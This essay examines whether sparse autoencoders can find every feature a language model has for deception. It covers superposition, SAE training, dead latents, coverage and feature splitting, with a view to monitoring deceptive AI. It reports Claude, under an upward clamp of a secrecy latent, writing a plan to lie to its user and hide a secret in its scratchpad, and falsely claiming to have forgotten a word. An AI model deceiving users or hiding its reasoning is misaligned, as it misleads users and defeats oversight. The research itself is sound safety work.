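# Can sparse autoencoders list every feature a model has for one concept?

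## What it would take to list every feature of one concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can interpret. Each part is a unit that responds to some inputs and stays at zero on nearly all others. Researchers have found units for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in computer code, flattery, and secrecy. One training run yields thousands or millions of units, and researchers could search them for everything related to deception, then monitor or remove what they find. This would work only if the set of units were complete for deception, and "complete" needs a careful definition.

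### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Later layers compute their output from these activations, so a person who could read them could in principle see whether anything in them concerned deceit.

Reading a model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a tiny one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The paper also points out that going through the possible activation vectors is hopeless, because the volume of the space grows exponentially with its dimension. One has to break the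 space into independent pieces before searching or enumerating it.

The standard proposal for what the pieces are comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, another Anthropic paper. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. If the features present on a token have strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, then the activation vector is roughly their weighted sum,

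$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

The familiar illustration is the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model can store more than $m$ features if their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. This works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the smallest possible case. Two features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ is the estimate of $f_1$, and the positive part of $-h$ is the estimate of $f_2$. These estimates are wrong only when both features are present at once and cancel, which happens with probability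 $p^2$. This readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. A purely linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are, so a simple linear test can do badly on a feature that the model does store.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anybody designing it. They trained small networks to compress a list of synthetic features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. When the layer had 5 dimensions and all 20 features were nearly always present, the networks kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the researchers made each feature appear less often, the networks stored more of them, along overlapping directions. The researchers say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. If it does, nobody can list a language model's features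 by listing its neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions after the fact. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $D$ entries and passes it through an encoder, which computes a strength for each of $M$ units. These units are the SAE's latents. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, the strength of latent $i$ is

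$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and training sets the weights $u_i$ and the offset $b_i$. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up one direction $d_i$ per latent:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The full set of latents is the dictionary, and $M$ is its width. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

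$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big].$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. If training minimized only this term and $M$ were at least twice $D$, the SAE could copy $x$ perfectly by giving every coordinate one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values, which would teach us nothing. The L1 penalty increases with the strength of each latent, so it pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. It includes the factor $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the latents any sparser.

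As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly. Suppose that on some token a single latent with a direction of length 1 should fire at strength $a$. The loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is then smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent fires too weakly by $\lambda/2$, or not at all if $a \le \lambda/2$. Templeton and colleagues believed that this shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

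Later designs impose sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest encoder outputs on each token, setting the rest to zero. In the notation of Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, the encoder becomes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big).$$

A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$ and uses

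$$\sigma_\theta(t) = \mathbf{1}[t > \theta]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(t),$$

so that an output below the threshold becomes zero and one above it passes through at full strength. The penalty here falls on the number of active latents, whatever their strength. That count jumps as a latent crosses its threshold, so its ordinary gradient is no use for training, and the method substitutes an estimated one.

Suppose an encoder outputs 3.0, 0.9 and 0.2 for three latents on one token. A plain ReLU keeps all three. TopK with $K = 2$ keeps 3.0 and 0.9 because they are the two largest, while JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps them because they exceed their thresholds. This difference matters when looking for deception. In a TopK dictionary, a weak latent for deceit may not fire on a passage with a lot of other content, because other latents can respond more strongly on the same token. In a JumpReLU dictionary,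 the latent fires whenever its own output exceeds its threshold, however strongly the others respond.

In any of these designs, L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and L0 was below 300 in all three. Each token is therefore described by fewer than 300 latents on average, out of the millions available.

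These losses reward rebuilding activations from few latents, and no term in them measures meaning. Researchers have found that many of the latents are interpretable, but the losses do not guarantee this. More powerful methods for finding sparse decompositions exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the model itself cannot use. They preferred the SAE partly because its encoder resembles an ordinary layer of a language model.

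### Where the hope of a list came from

The argument for listing features predates the SAEs now used to list them. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate". Testing cannot provide that confidence, because it covers only the inputs somebody tried. They argued that enumerating all features would provide a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation. Researchers could then begin to make statements such as "no circuit of this type exists", where a circuit is a group of connected features that carries out some computation. Enumeration would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Interpretability researchers often call this programme enumerative safety.

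Chris Olah, who leads this line of work at Anthropic, restated the idea in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He noted that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs, while a claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any seen in training. A complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over" and so, in some sense, a way to cover all of a model's behaviour. Olah called this a "vague, highly speculative idea", and it depended on solving the problems of superposition and the size of large models.

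The main complication appears in a footnote to the 2022 paper. A model that has to represent the world can be expected to represent its unsavoury parts too, so a full list of its features is unlikely to show that it has none for deceptive behaviour. The footnote suggests a subtler claim, that none of the features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. Verifying this would require finding every deception feature, but not the features for unrelated concepts such as bridges, Korean text or basketball.

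Another reason to ask for a complete list for a single threat is that listing every feature in a model would be a much larger task. Templeton and colleagues (2024) wrote that they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had reached it. They thought that finding every feature with the methods of the time would take far more computation than training the model had. Safety arguments also tend to treat risks separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. It sorts risks into areas that call for different defences and puts deception under misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm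 against its developer's intent. A developer working this way would want evidence about deception in particular, and a full list of deception features would be part of that evidence.

But restricting the question gives up the protection against unforeseen dangers that made the original idea attractive. It may also save less work than it seems to. An SAE trained on general text learns features for everything at once, and to be sure that the dictionary isn't missing a deception feature, one needs to know something about whatever it left out.

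A list may also not be the right tool for a concept that has already been named. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, can detect such a concept without any dictionary. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have done poorly when the user specifies the concept beforehand and well when the user wants to discover concepts. Listing the features for one threat, such as deception, falls between these two cases. The user knows the word "deception" but not which pieces, if any, the model divides it into, and a probe trained on the forms of deception that somebody thought of will not identify those pieces.

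### Concept, feature, latent

Papers in this field use "feature" to mean at least two things, and the question makes sense only if they are kept separate. Templeton and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both call the units of an SAE features. Shi and colleagues call them latents, because an SAE is supposed to help establish whether those units match the model's features.

A concept, as Peng and colleagues define it, is a qualitative characteristic, put into words, that an input may or may not have. The people asking the question choose the concept, which here is deception, and they can specify it with a definition or a set of labelled examples. A feature is a variable that the model itself represents. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define the term more exactly. They considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, roughly that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently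 large network would devote a neuron of its own. A latent is one unit of one SAE, and a second training run on the same model would produce a different set of latents.

Human concepts, the model's features and the autoencoder's latents need not match one to one. A model might have separate features for white lies, fraud, feints in sport and its own false statements, all of which an English speaker would call deception. It might also have no feature that covers exactly what the English word covers. A latent may correspond to one feature, to a mixture of features, or to only part of a feature, since a wider dictionary often divides a broad latent into several narrower ones (feature splitting). Listing "every feature for deception" therefore means matching a human word to a set of variables inside the model, using a dictionary that captures those variables imperfectly.

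### Three ways for a latent to be about deception

There are three reasonable criteria for deciding which latents in a dictionary are relevant to a concept, and they give different sets of latents.

**By description**, a latent counts if its label mentions deception. Because there are millions of latents, a language model writes the labels. Peng and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the labelling model receives texts on which the latent fires strongly and texts on which it does not, and names what the first group has in common. To score the label, the investigator has a language model mark which new texts contain the named concept, then measures how well the marks agree with the latent's activity. Templeton and colleagues checked some of their labels by having Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the label fitted the text where the latent fired. This check shows that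 the concept is usually present when the latent is active. A list meant to catch every case also requires the latent to be active whenever the concept is present, which the check does not show.

A latent counts **by prediction** if its firing helps to tell deceptive outputs from honest ones, whatever its label. To find latents for insecure code, Templeton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on latent activity over a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. The same could be done with honest and deceptive transcripts. But prediction alone is weak evidence that a latent represents deception. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input linearly readable, so a property can be readable from the activations without the network using it. A latent can also fire for innocent reasons. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a latent for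 harmful AI might fire because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless.

Judged **by effect**, a latent counts if changing its strength changes deceptive behaviour. Researchers usually test this by clamping, which means fixing the latent at zero or at some multiple of its highest observed strength and reading what the model then writes. This criterion bears most directly on safety, but a large upward clamp pushes the model into a state it might never reach by itself. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Claude produced racist text, and they cautioned that this did not mean it would do so in normal operation. Setting a latent to zero instead tests whether behaviour that already occurs depends on it.

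How strongly a latent fires can be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output, even in a simple factual task. When the model had to supply "Sacramento" as the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Templeton and colleagues removed the active latents one at a time. Of the ten that fired most strongly over the prompt, only three were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked in the top five by effect but only seventieth by firing strength. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but one clear case is enough to show that effect has to be measured directly rather than inferred from firing strength.

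Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. Prediction supports the lowest two claims, that information is present in the activations and that a decoder of a stated kind can read it. Evidence of an effect supports the fifth, that an intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. A label alone does not support a claim at any level, because it describes when a latent fires but not what the network does with it.

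All this clarifies Templeton and colleagues' warning about reading too much into the existence of such latents. They distinguish "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A latent that fires on stories of betrayal is evidence of the knowledge, which any model trained on a broad sample of human writing will have. If clamping a latent makes the model write a plan to mislead someone, that is evidence of the capability. Evidence of actual lying would have to come from the model's ordinary operation: a false answer that nobody induced, signs that the model had the true answer available, and latents whose removal changes the outcome. None of the three criteria provides all this evidence alone. A list of latents identifies which variables to watch, but Templeton and colleagues consider it more interesting to ask when they activate.

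### Dictionary coverage and search recall

Once an investigator has chosen a criterion, a list can still be incomplete for two unrelated reasons. The dictionary may lack some of the model's deception features. Or the dictionary may have them and the investigator may overlook them. The measures for these are

$$\text{dictionary coverage} = \frac{\text{target features that the dictionary contains}}{\text{target features in the model}}$$

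$$\text{search recall} = \frac{\text{relevant latents that the investigator finds}}{\text{relevant latents in the dictionary}}$$

Suppose a model has exactly ten features for deception. One team trains a dictionary that contains four of them, with one latent each, and finds all four latents. Its recall is 100% and its coverage is 40%. A second team trains a dictionary with one latent for each of the ten features but finds only four of those latents. Its coverage is 100% and its recall is 40%. Both teams publish a list of four latents, and readers can't tell from the lists whether the dictionary or the search was incomplete. To find more of the features, the first team needs another dictionary, while the second needs to keep searching the one it has.

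In this example, multiplying coverage by recall gives the share of the model's deception features that end up on the list. This calculation fails when features and latents do not match one to one. If one of the ten features had split into five latents, a team could find all five and raise its recall considerably, but it would have found only one feature.

Of the two, coverage is much harder to measure. A dictionary has a finite number of latents, so one could in principle inspect each and apply the chosen criterion, although Templeton and colleagues had too many to check them all and searched instead. But coverage is the fraction of the model's deception features that the dictionary contains, and nobody knows how many such features a real language model has. That number may not even be well defined. Measuring coverage also requires deciding how closely a latent must match a feature for the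 dictionary to count as containing it. A latent might point in nearly the right direction but miss a third of the cases, or fire in all the right cases and in some wrong ones.

Both measures also apply to only one place in the network. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They suspected that large models spread some features across several layers, and a dictionary for one layer cannot properly capture a feature that later layers partly represent. Even full coverage of the middle layer would not cover the whole model.

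### Hard cases

A latent for fiction about liars, which fires on con artists in novels and double agents in films, satisfies the description criterion. It would also predict deception well if the labelled examples were stories, but perhaps not at all if they were false answers given by the model. Templeton and colleagues found similar latents. One that they labelled as treacherous turns fires on companies that win people's trust and then bring in advertisements, and one for biding time and hiding strength fires on tales of long-delayed revenge. Such latents may represent only knowledge of the world, but they have to stay on the list as candidates until an experiment on their effects rules them out. The same study found that many latents respond both to discussion of a thing and to instances of it. The one for insecure code, for example, responds to essays about vulnerabilities and to vulnerable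 programs. The latent that responds to liars in novels might likewise be involved when the model itself misleads somebody.

One real case is the latent for "secrecy or discreetness". Its strongest examples include covert operations and a person who could have given money under a pseudonym. An anonymous donor deceives nobody in the ordinary sense, so a strict reading of the label would leave the latent off the list. But when Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret in its scratchpad (a space for working before the reply). Judged by that effect, the latent belongs on the list, at least for upward clamps. The experiment did not test whether the model's ordinary lies depend on it.

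Experiments can't settle whether a latent for poker bluffs counts as a deception feature, because that depends on how deception is defined. A bluff is an attempt to create a false belief, but in a game whose players have all agreed to bluffing. Changing the definition changes both measures even when the model and the dictionary stay the same. A dictionary with no latent for bluffs may be complete if bluffs don't count as deception, but its coverage falls if they do. Shah and colleagues give as an example of misalignment an AI system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. Someone worried about that would probably exclude card games from the target concept, but would still want to know whether the bluffing latent fires when the model negotiates on a user's behalf. The boundary of the concept has to be set before anyone sees which latents turn up.

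A search by label can miss a latent that has a harmless description but affects deceptive output. Templeton and colleagues found one while studying a simple untruth. They asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, though a model of its kind cannot forget a word that remains in the conversation. One of the latents active just before the answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and it fires on characters in a quandary. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not actually forget. They remarked that they might not have predicted this latent's involvement. An investigator who searched the labels for "lie", "deceive" and "mislead" would have missed it, but could still report a recall of 100% if relevance were judged by description.

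The effect criterion includes this latent, but it also includes far too many others. Raising the latent for inner conflict made the answer more truthful, and so did raising another for openness and honesty, so a list of every latent that changes deceptive output will include some that work against deception. It will also include many with no special connection to deception. For example, disturbing a latent for English grammar badly enough will stop the model from telling convincing lies, but it will disrupt everything else the model does too. To be usable, the criterion must count a latent only if changing it alters deception more than it alters comparable honest output. It must also fix in advance how large a clamp is allowed and how large an effect counts. Different limits give lists of different lengths from the same dictionary, so a claim to have found every latent for deception has no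 definite meaning until somebody states the limits.

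## Rare concepts and latents that never fire

Nobody has a list of a model's deception features to check a dictionary against, but some other concepts have known members, such as the 32 boroughs of London. Templeton and colleagues used groups like this to estimate how many of the things Claude 3 Sonnet had learned about had a latent in their dictionaries.

### Looking for the London boroughs

For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded which latents fired on the last token. They kept the five that fired most strongly and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned Feynman only as an example of a mid-century physicist would fail, but one that described such physicists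 and added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

Claude could name every London borough when asked, and tens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but the search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32.

True coverage could be higher than 60%, because the search would have missed a borough's latent if it ranked sixth or fired on an earlier token of the name. The model may also recall some boroughs without having a separate feature for each, in which case 32 is the wrong denominator. Still, this was an easy test compared with deception. The investigators knew every borough in advance and knew that the model could recall them, yet found no latents for about two in five.

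### The frequency rule

To learn what determines whether a concept gets a latent, Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single words that have few other meanings and vary widely in frequency. They estimated each word's frequency by counting how often it appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAE's training data. This overcounts a few words, such as "lead".

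Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a latent, and elements that it mentions rarely or never did not. The frequency a concept needed was similar in all four categories, but it depended on the size of the dictionary. Let $M_{\text{live}}$ be the number of latents that are not dead, where a dead latent is one that did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept then had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

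$$p_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{live}}} .$$

When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve. The rule uses live latents rather than all latents, and this makes a large difference for the biggest dictionary:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
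|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents.

By the rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is 85 times as many as the largest of the three has. If 65% of the latents still died, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. According to Templeton and colleagues, if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so 85 times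 as many of both would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

The training loss gives one reason to expect a rule like this, because it is an average over tokens. If a concept appears with frequency $p$, and a latent for it would lower the loss by $\Delta$ each time it appears, the latent lowers the average loss by $p\Delta$. A dictionary of limited size therefore lowers the loss most by using its latents for the concepts with the largest $p\Delta$, regardless of how dangerous those concepts are. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about a link to Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency, the rarest one it learns would have a frequency inversely proportional to the dictionary's size, as they found.

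A great many concepts may fall below the threshold. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah noted that the large dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He thought that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to resolve without a major advance.

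A dictionary with no single latent for a concept may still represent it. Templeton and colleagues stress that several latents can express a concept together. In their example, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would be enough to pick out New York City. A particular kind of deception might likewise appear as a latent for false statements firing together with one for reassuring a customer. But a list of single latents would not include this combination, so an investigator could see each latent fire thousands of times for innocent reasons and never look at the cases where they fire together.

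### Why latents die, and how to keep them alive

Since the rule depends on live latents, dead ones waste capacity that could have gone to rarer concepts. Ordinary training cannot adjust a dead latent's own encoder weights. The latent's strength is zero on every token and stays zero after a small change to these weights, so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero. The latent can revive only if other parts of the SAE change. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive encoder output can also die if other latents have the $K$ largest outputs on every token.

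Some latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the average activation $\mu$. At the start of training, when the offsets are zero, the encoder output of latent $i$ is

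$$u_i \cdot x = u_i \cdot \mu + u_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

and the first term is the same for every input. In their example, one coordinate of the activation stays near 1,000 whatever the input, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ on that coordinate starts 10 below zero, and nothing in the rest of the input is likely to lift it high enough to fire. A latent with a weight of $+0.01$ fires on everything.

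Simon and colleagues summarise the problem with one number, $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviations of the coordinates. With ReLU, the expected share of latents that are dead at the start is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 if one checks 100,000 inputs. This gives 1 latent in 100,000 when $\gamma$ is 1, about 20% when it is 5, and about 39% when it is 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Competition between latents pushes the share much higher in a TopK SAE. Some of these latents revive as training goes on, either because competing latents shrink or because the offset that the SAE subtracts from every input gradually absorbs the mean. The second process is very slow when $\gamma$ is large, and 75% to 90% of latents can remain dead even after 2 million training steps.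 Subtracting the mean from the activations before training removes most of the problem: on AlphaFold3, the share dead at the start fell from 98% to under 5%.

Dead latents are easier to avoid in language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, using a layer near the middle of each. Avoiding dead latents can be harder elsewhere in a language model. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a 2025 paper, reports more of them in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B wherever the activations effectively occupy fewer dimensions. The problem was worst at the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The paper proposes initializing the latents inside the subspace that the activations occupy.

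Bricken and colleagues had dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means periodically resetting them to point towards inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, work done at OpenAI, found that up to 90% of latents died without any countermeasure. They made two changes. They started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, AuxK flags latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens. It takes the few hundred flagged latents with the largest encoder outputs and uses them to rebuild what the main reconstruction left out. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the leftover and $\hat{e}$ is their attempt at it, the full loss is

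$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically $1/32$. The dead latents now get a gradient, and it moves them towards whatever the live ones fail to capture. The extra computation is about 10%. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than Templeton and colleagues got from a dictionary twice as wide.

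Later work has mostly confirmed that the remedy works. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), at least 99% of latents stayed alive with an auxiliary loss of this kind. Without it, 61% to 83% died in the three layers tested with a standard encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 in any run at the recorded checkpoints. Results are more mixed in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which covers SAEs for text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare documents. The auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 when 64 latents were active at a time, but only from 1,296 to 184 when 128 were active. All these dictionaries are much smaller than the ones for Claude and GPT-4. Even so, having 65% of latents dead now looks like a fault of the 2024 training method rather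 than a limit on SAEs.

Keeping latents alive can improve coverage as well as reconstruction. Simon and colleagues found that, on the protein model ESM3, an SAE trained after subtracting the mean recovered more biological concepts than an ordinary SAE with four times as many latents.

But a working latent for a very rare concept can meet the definition of "dead". Suppose a latent works perfectly and fires at random, on average once in every 100 million tokens. The chance that it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, so it will usually count as dead. For a latent that fires once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, gives examples of latents that count as dead but still fire occasionally. It attributes them to poor training, but the count of dead latents alone doesn't distinguish a badly trained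 latent from one for a rare concept.

AuxK, the standard remedy for dead latents, keeps pushing any latent it flags as dead towards other uses, so a rare latent can be changed as well as mislabelled. Gao and colleagues note that one firing per 10 million tokens is therefore "in some sense the minimum density", although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some latents fire less often. A longer window before flagging would lower this minimum. With the usual window, AuxK works against keeping a latent for a once-in-a-billion concept.

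### Text about deception and the model's own deception

People write about lies constantly, in novels, news reports and court records, so deception in general should be far above the frequency threshold for getting a latent in any of these dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found several such latents. Situational awareness, which means a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in (for example, that somebody is testing it), should also be above the threshold, because stories about machines that become self-aware are common too. When the researchers asked Claude questions about itself, the latents that fired included one for AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control, and another for fictional characters who realise that they are in a story. The researchers caution that this does not imply that the model is self-aware.

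However, a safety team mostly wants to know about a much narrower concept, such as the model misleading its user in the middle of a task. The relevant frequency is how often this happens in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data, with none of the human-assistant dialogues that Anthropic uses to fine-tune the model. Claude's own deception during a task may therefore have never or almost never appeared in that text.

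Adding some dialogues might not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 of the training text comes from the model's own transcripts, and that the model is deceiving somebody on one in 10,000 of those tokens. Deception then occurs on 1 in 100 million tokens of the training text. By the rule, an even chance of a dedicated latent would require about 100 million live latents, over eight times as many as the largest dictionary had. A behaviour can therefore be worryingly common in a model's transcripts and still be far too rare in the SAE's training text. If the transcripts made up a tenth of the text instead, the frequency would be 1 in 100,000, well within reach of the smallest dictionary.

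More hopefully, the general latent for deception may also fire when the model itself deceives. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond both to discussion of a thing and to instances of it, such as one for insecure code. They also found latents that respond to images, although the SAE was trained only on text. They hoped that an SAE whose training text includes abstract discussion of safety concerns would also catch specific cases. The images are better evidence for this than the insecure code, because real programs with vulnerabilities are common in ordinary training text. In either case, the latent can generalise only if the model uses the same direction for both things. Claude evidently does so for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and photographs of the bridge. We can't infer from the frequency rule whether it also does so for a liar in a novel and its own false report to a user.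 Templeton and colleagues call these observations very preliminary.

### Changing the training text

Templeton and colleagues found that frequent concepts get latents, but they could not tell whether frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's was responsible, because the two sets of text were very similar. If only the model's training mattered, choosing different text for the SAE would not help.

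An experiment in the September 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests that an SAE's training text does affect which latents it learns. The team looked for latents specific to biological weapons in the 34-million-latent dictionary and found few. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training mix. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens, and another important latent was about the spread of viral particles. The model was the same, so the change must come from the SAE's training text. But the team presented the result as preliminary and didn't count the new latents, so it is unclear how many of the missing latents the extra text added.

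Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested a method that needs less compute. They took an SAE already trained on general text and continued its training on text from one subject, which they collected by searching a large corpus for passages similar to a small set of examples. For physics, 9,200 tokens of examples led to 13.9 million tokens of retrieved text, which they used to retrain a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. For each latent, they listed the ten words its direction most promotes in the model's output, then counted how many of the words in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare words than an SAE given extra training on general text. The results for toxic language were similar. This is indirect evidence about concepts, because a latent can promote a rare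 word without representing the idea behind it.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether extra training can restore missing latents. They used a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies but relied heavily on gender. Removing the latents involved in gender should make it fairer, if the dictionary has them. They cut each dictionary to an eighth of its width so that many latents were certain to be missing. Accuracy on the worst-served group, such as male nurses, was 48.6% with the cut dictionaries and 76.0% with the full ones. After further training on 8 million tokens retrieved using five example biographies, the cut dictionaries reached 78.8%. The same training raised the full dictionaries to 88.5%, and 908 latents were active instead of 602. The extra training clearly brought back useful latents, although nobody compared them one by one with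 the ones that had been cut.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that it gives rare cases more weight. In place of the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ over a batch, they minimise

$$\tilde{L}_t = \frac{1}{t} \log\Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i} \Big).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token, from a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, so the rare token hardly affects it. With $t = 10$ the result is about 4.5, and training can reduce it substantially only by rebuilding the rare token better. In their experiments, this loss captured more rare words but slightly raised the average error. It also produced broader latents, which are better for detecting a rare concept but worse for controlling it precisely.

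Muhamed and colleagues name detecting deception as a possible use but did not test it. The retrieval has to start from examples of deception, and they warn that unrepresentative examples can lead to an SAE that misses relevant concepts. Stories about swindlers, for example, would retrieve more stories about swindlers. To get latents for the model's own deception, an investigator would have to start from transcripts in which the model deceives somebody, and so would need to have caught it at least a few times already. The retrieved text may then include related forms of deception that the investigator had not thought of, but only if they resemble the examples closely enough for the search to find them.

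## How the list changes with the size of the dictionary

Widening the dictionary helps it capture rarer concepts, up to a point, but it also changes the latents that a smaller dictionary would find. Some of the smaller dictionary's latents reappear almost unchanged, others split into several latents, and some vanish. An investigator who lists the deception latents at two widths may therefore find that the longer list doesn't contain everything in the shorter one. Researchers disagree about whether such lists stabilize as the width grows.

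### Splitting and new latents

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting". Their clearest example is base64, a code that writes binary data as ordinary letters and digits. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, has one latent that seems to fire on all base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents cover roughly the same text. One fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it fires on and found readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 has many more base64 latents. The researchers weren't looking for different kinds of base64, so splitting can reveal parts of a concept that an investigator would not have thought to search for, which is much of the reason for wanting a list of deception latents.

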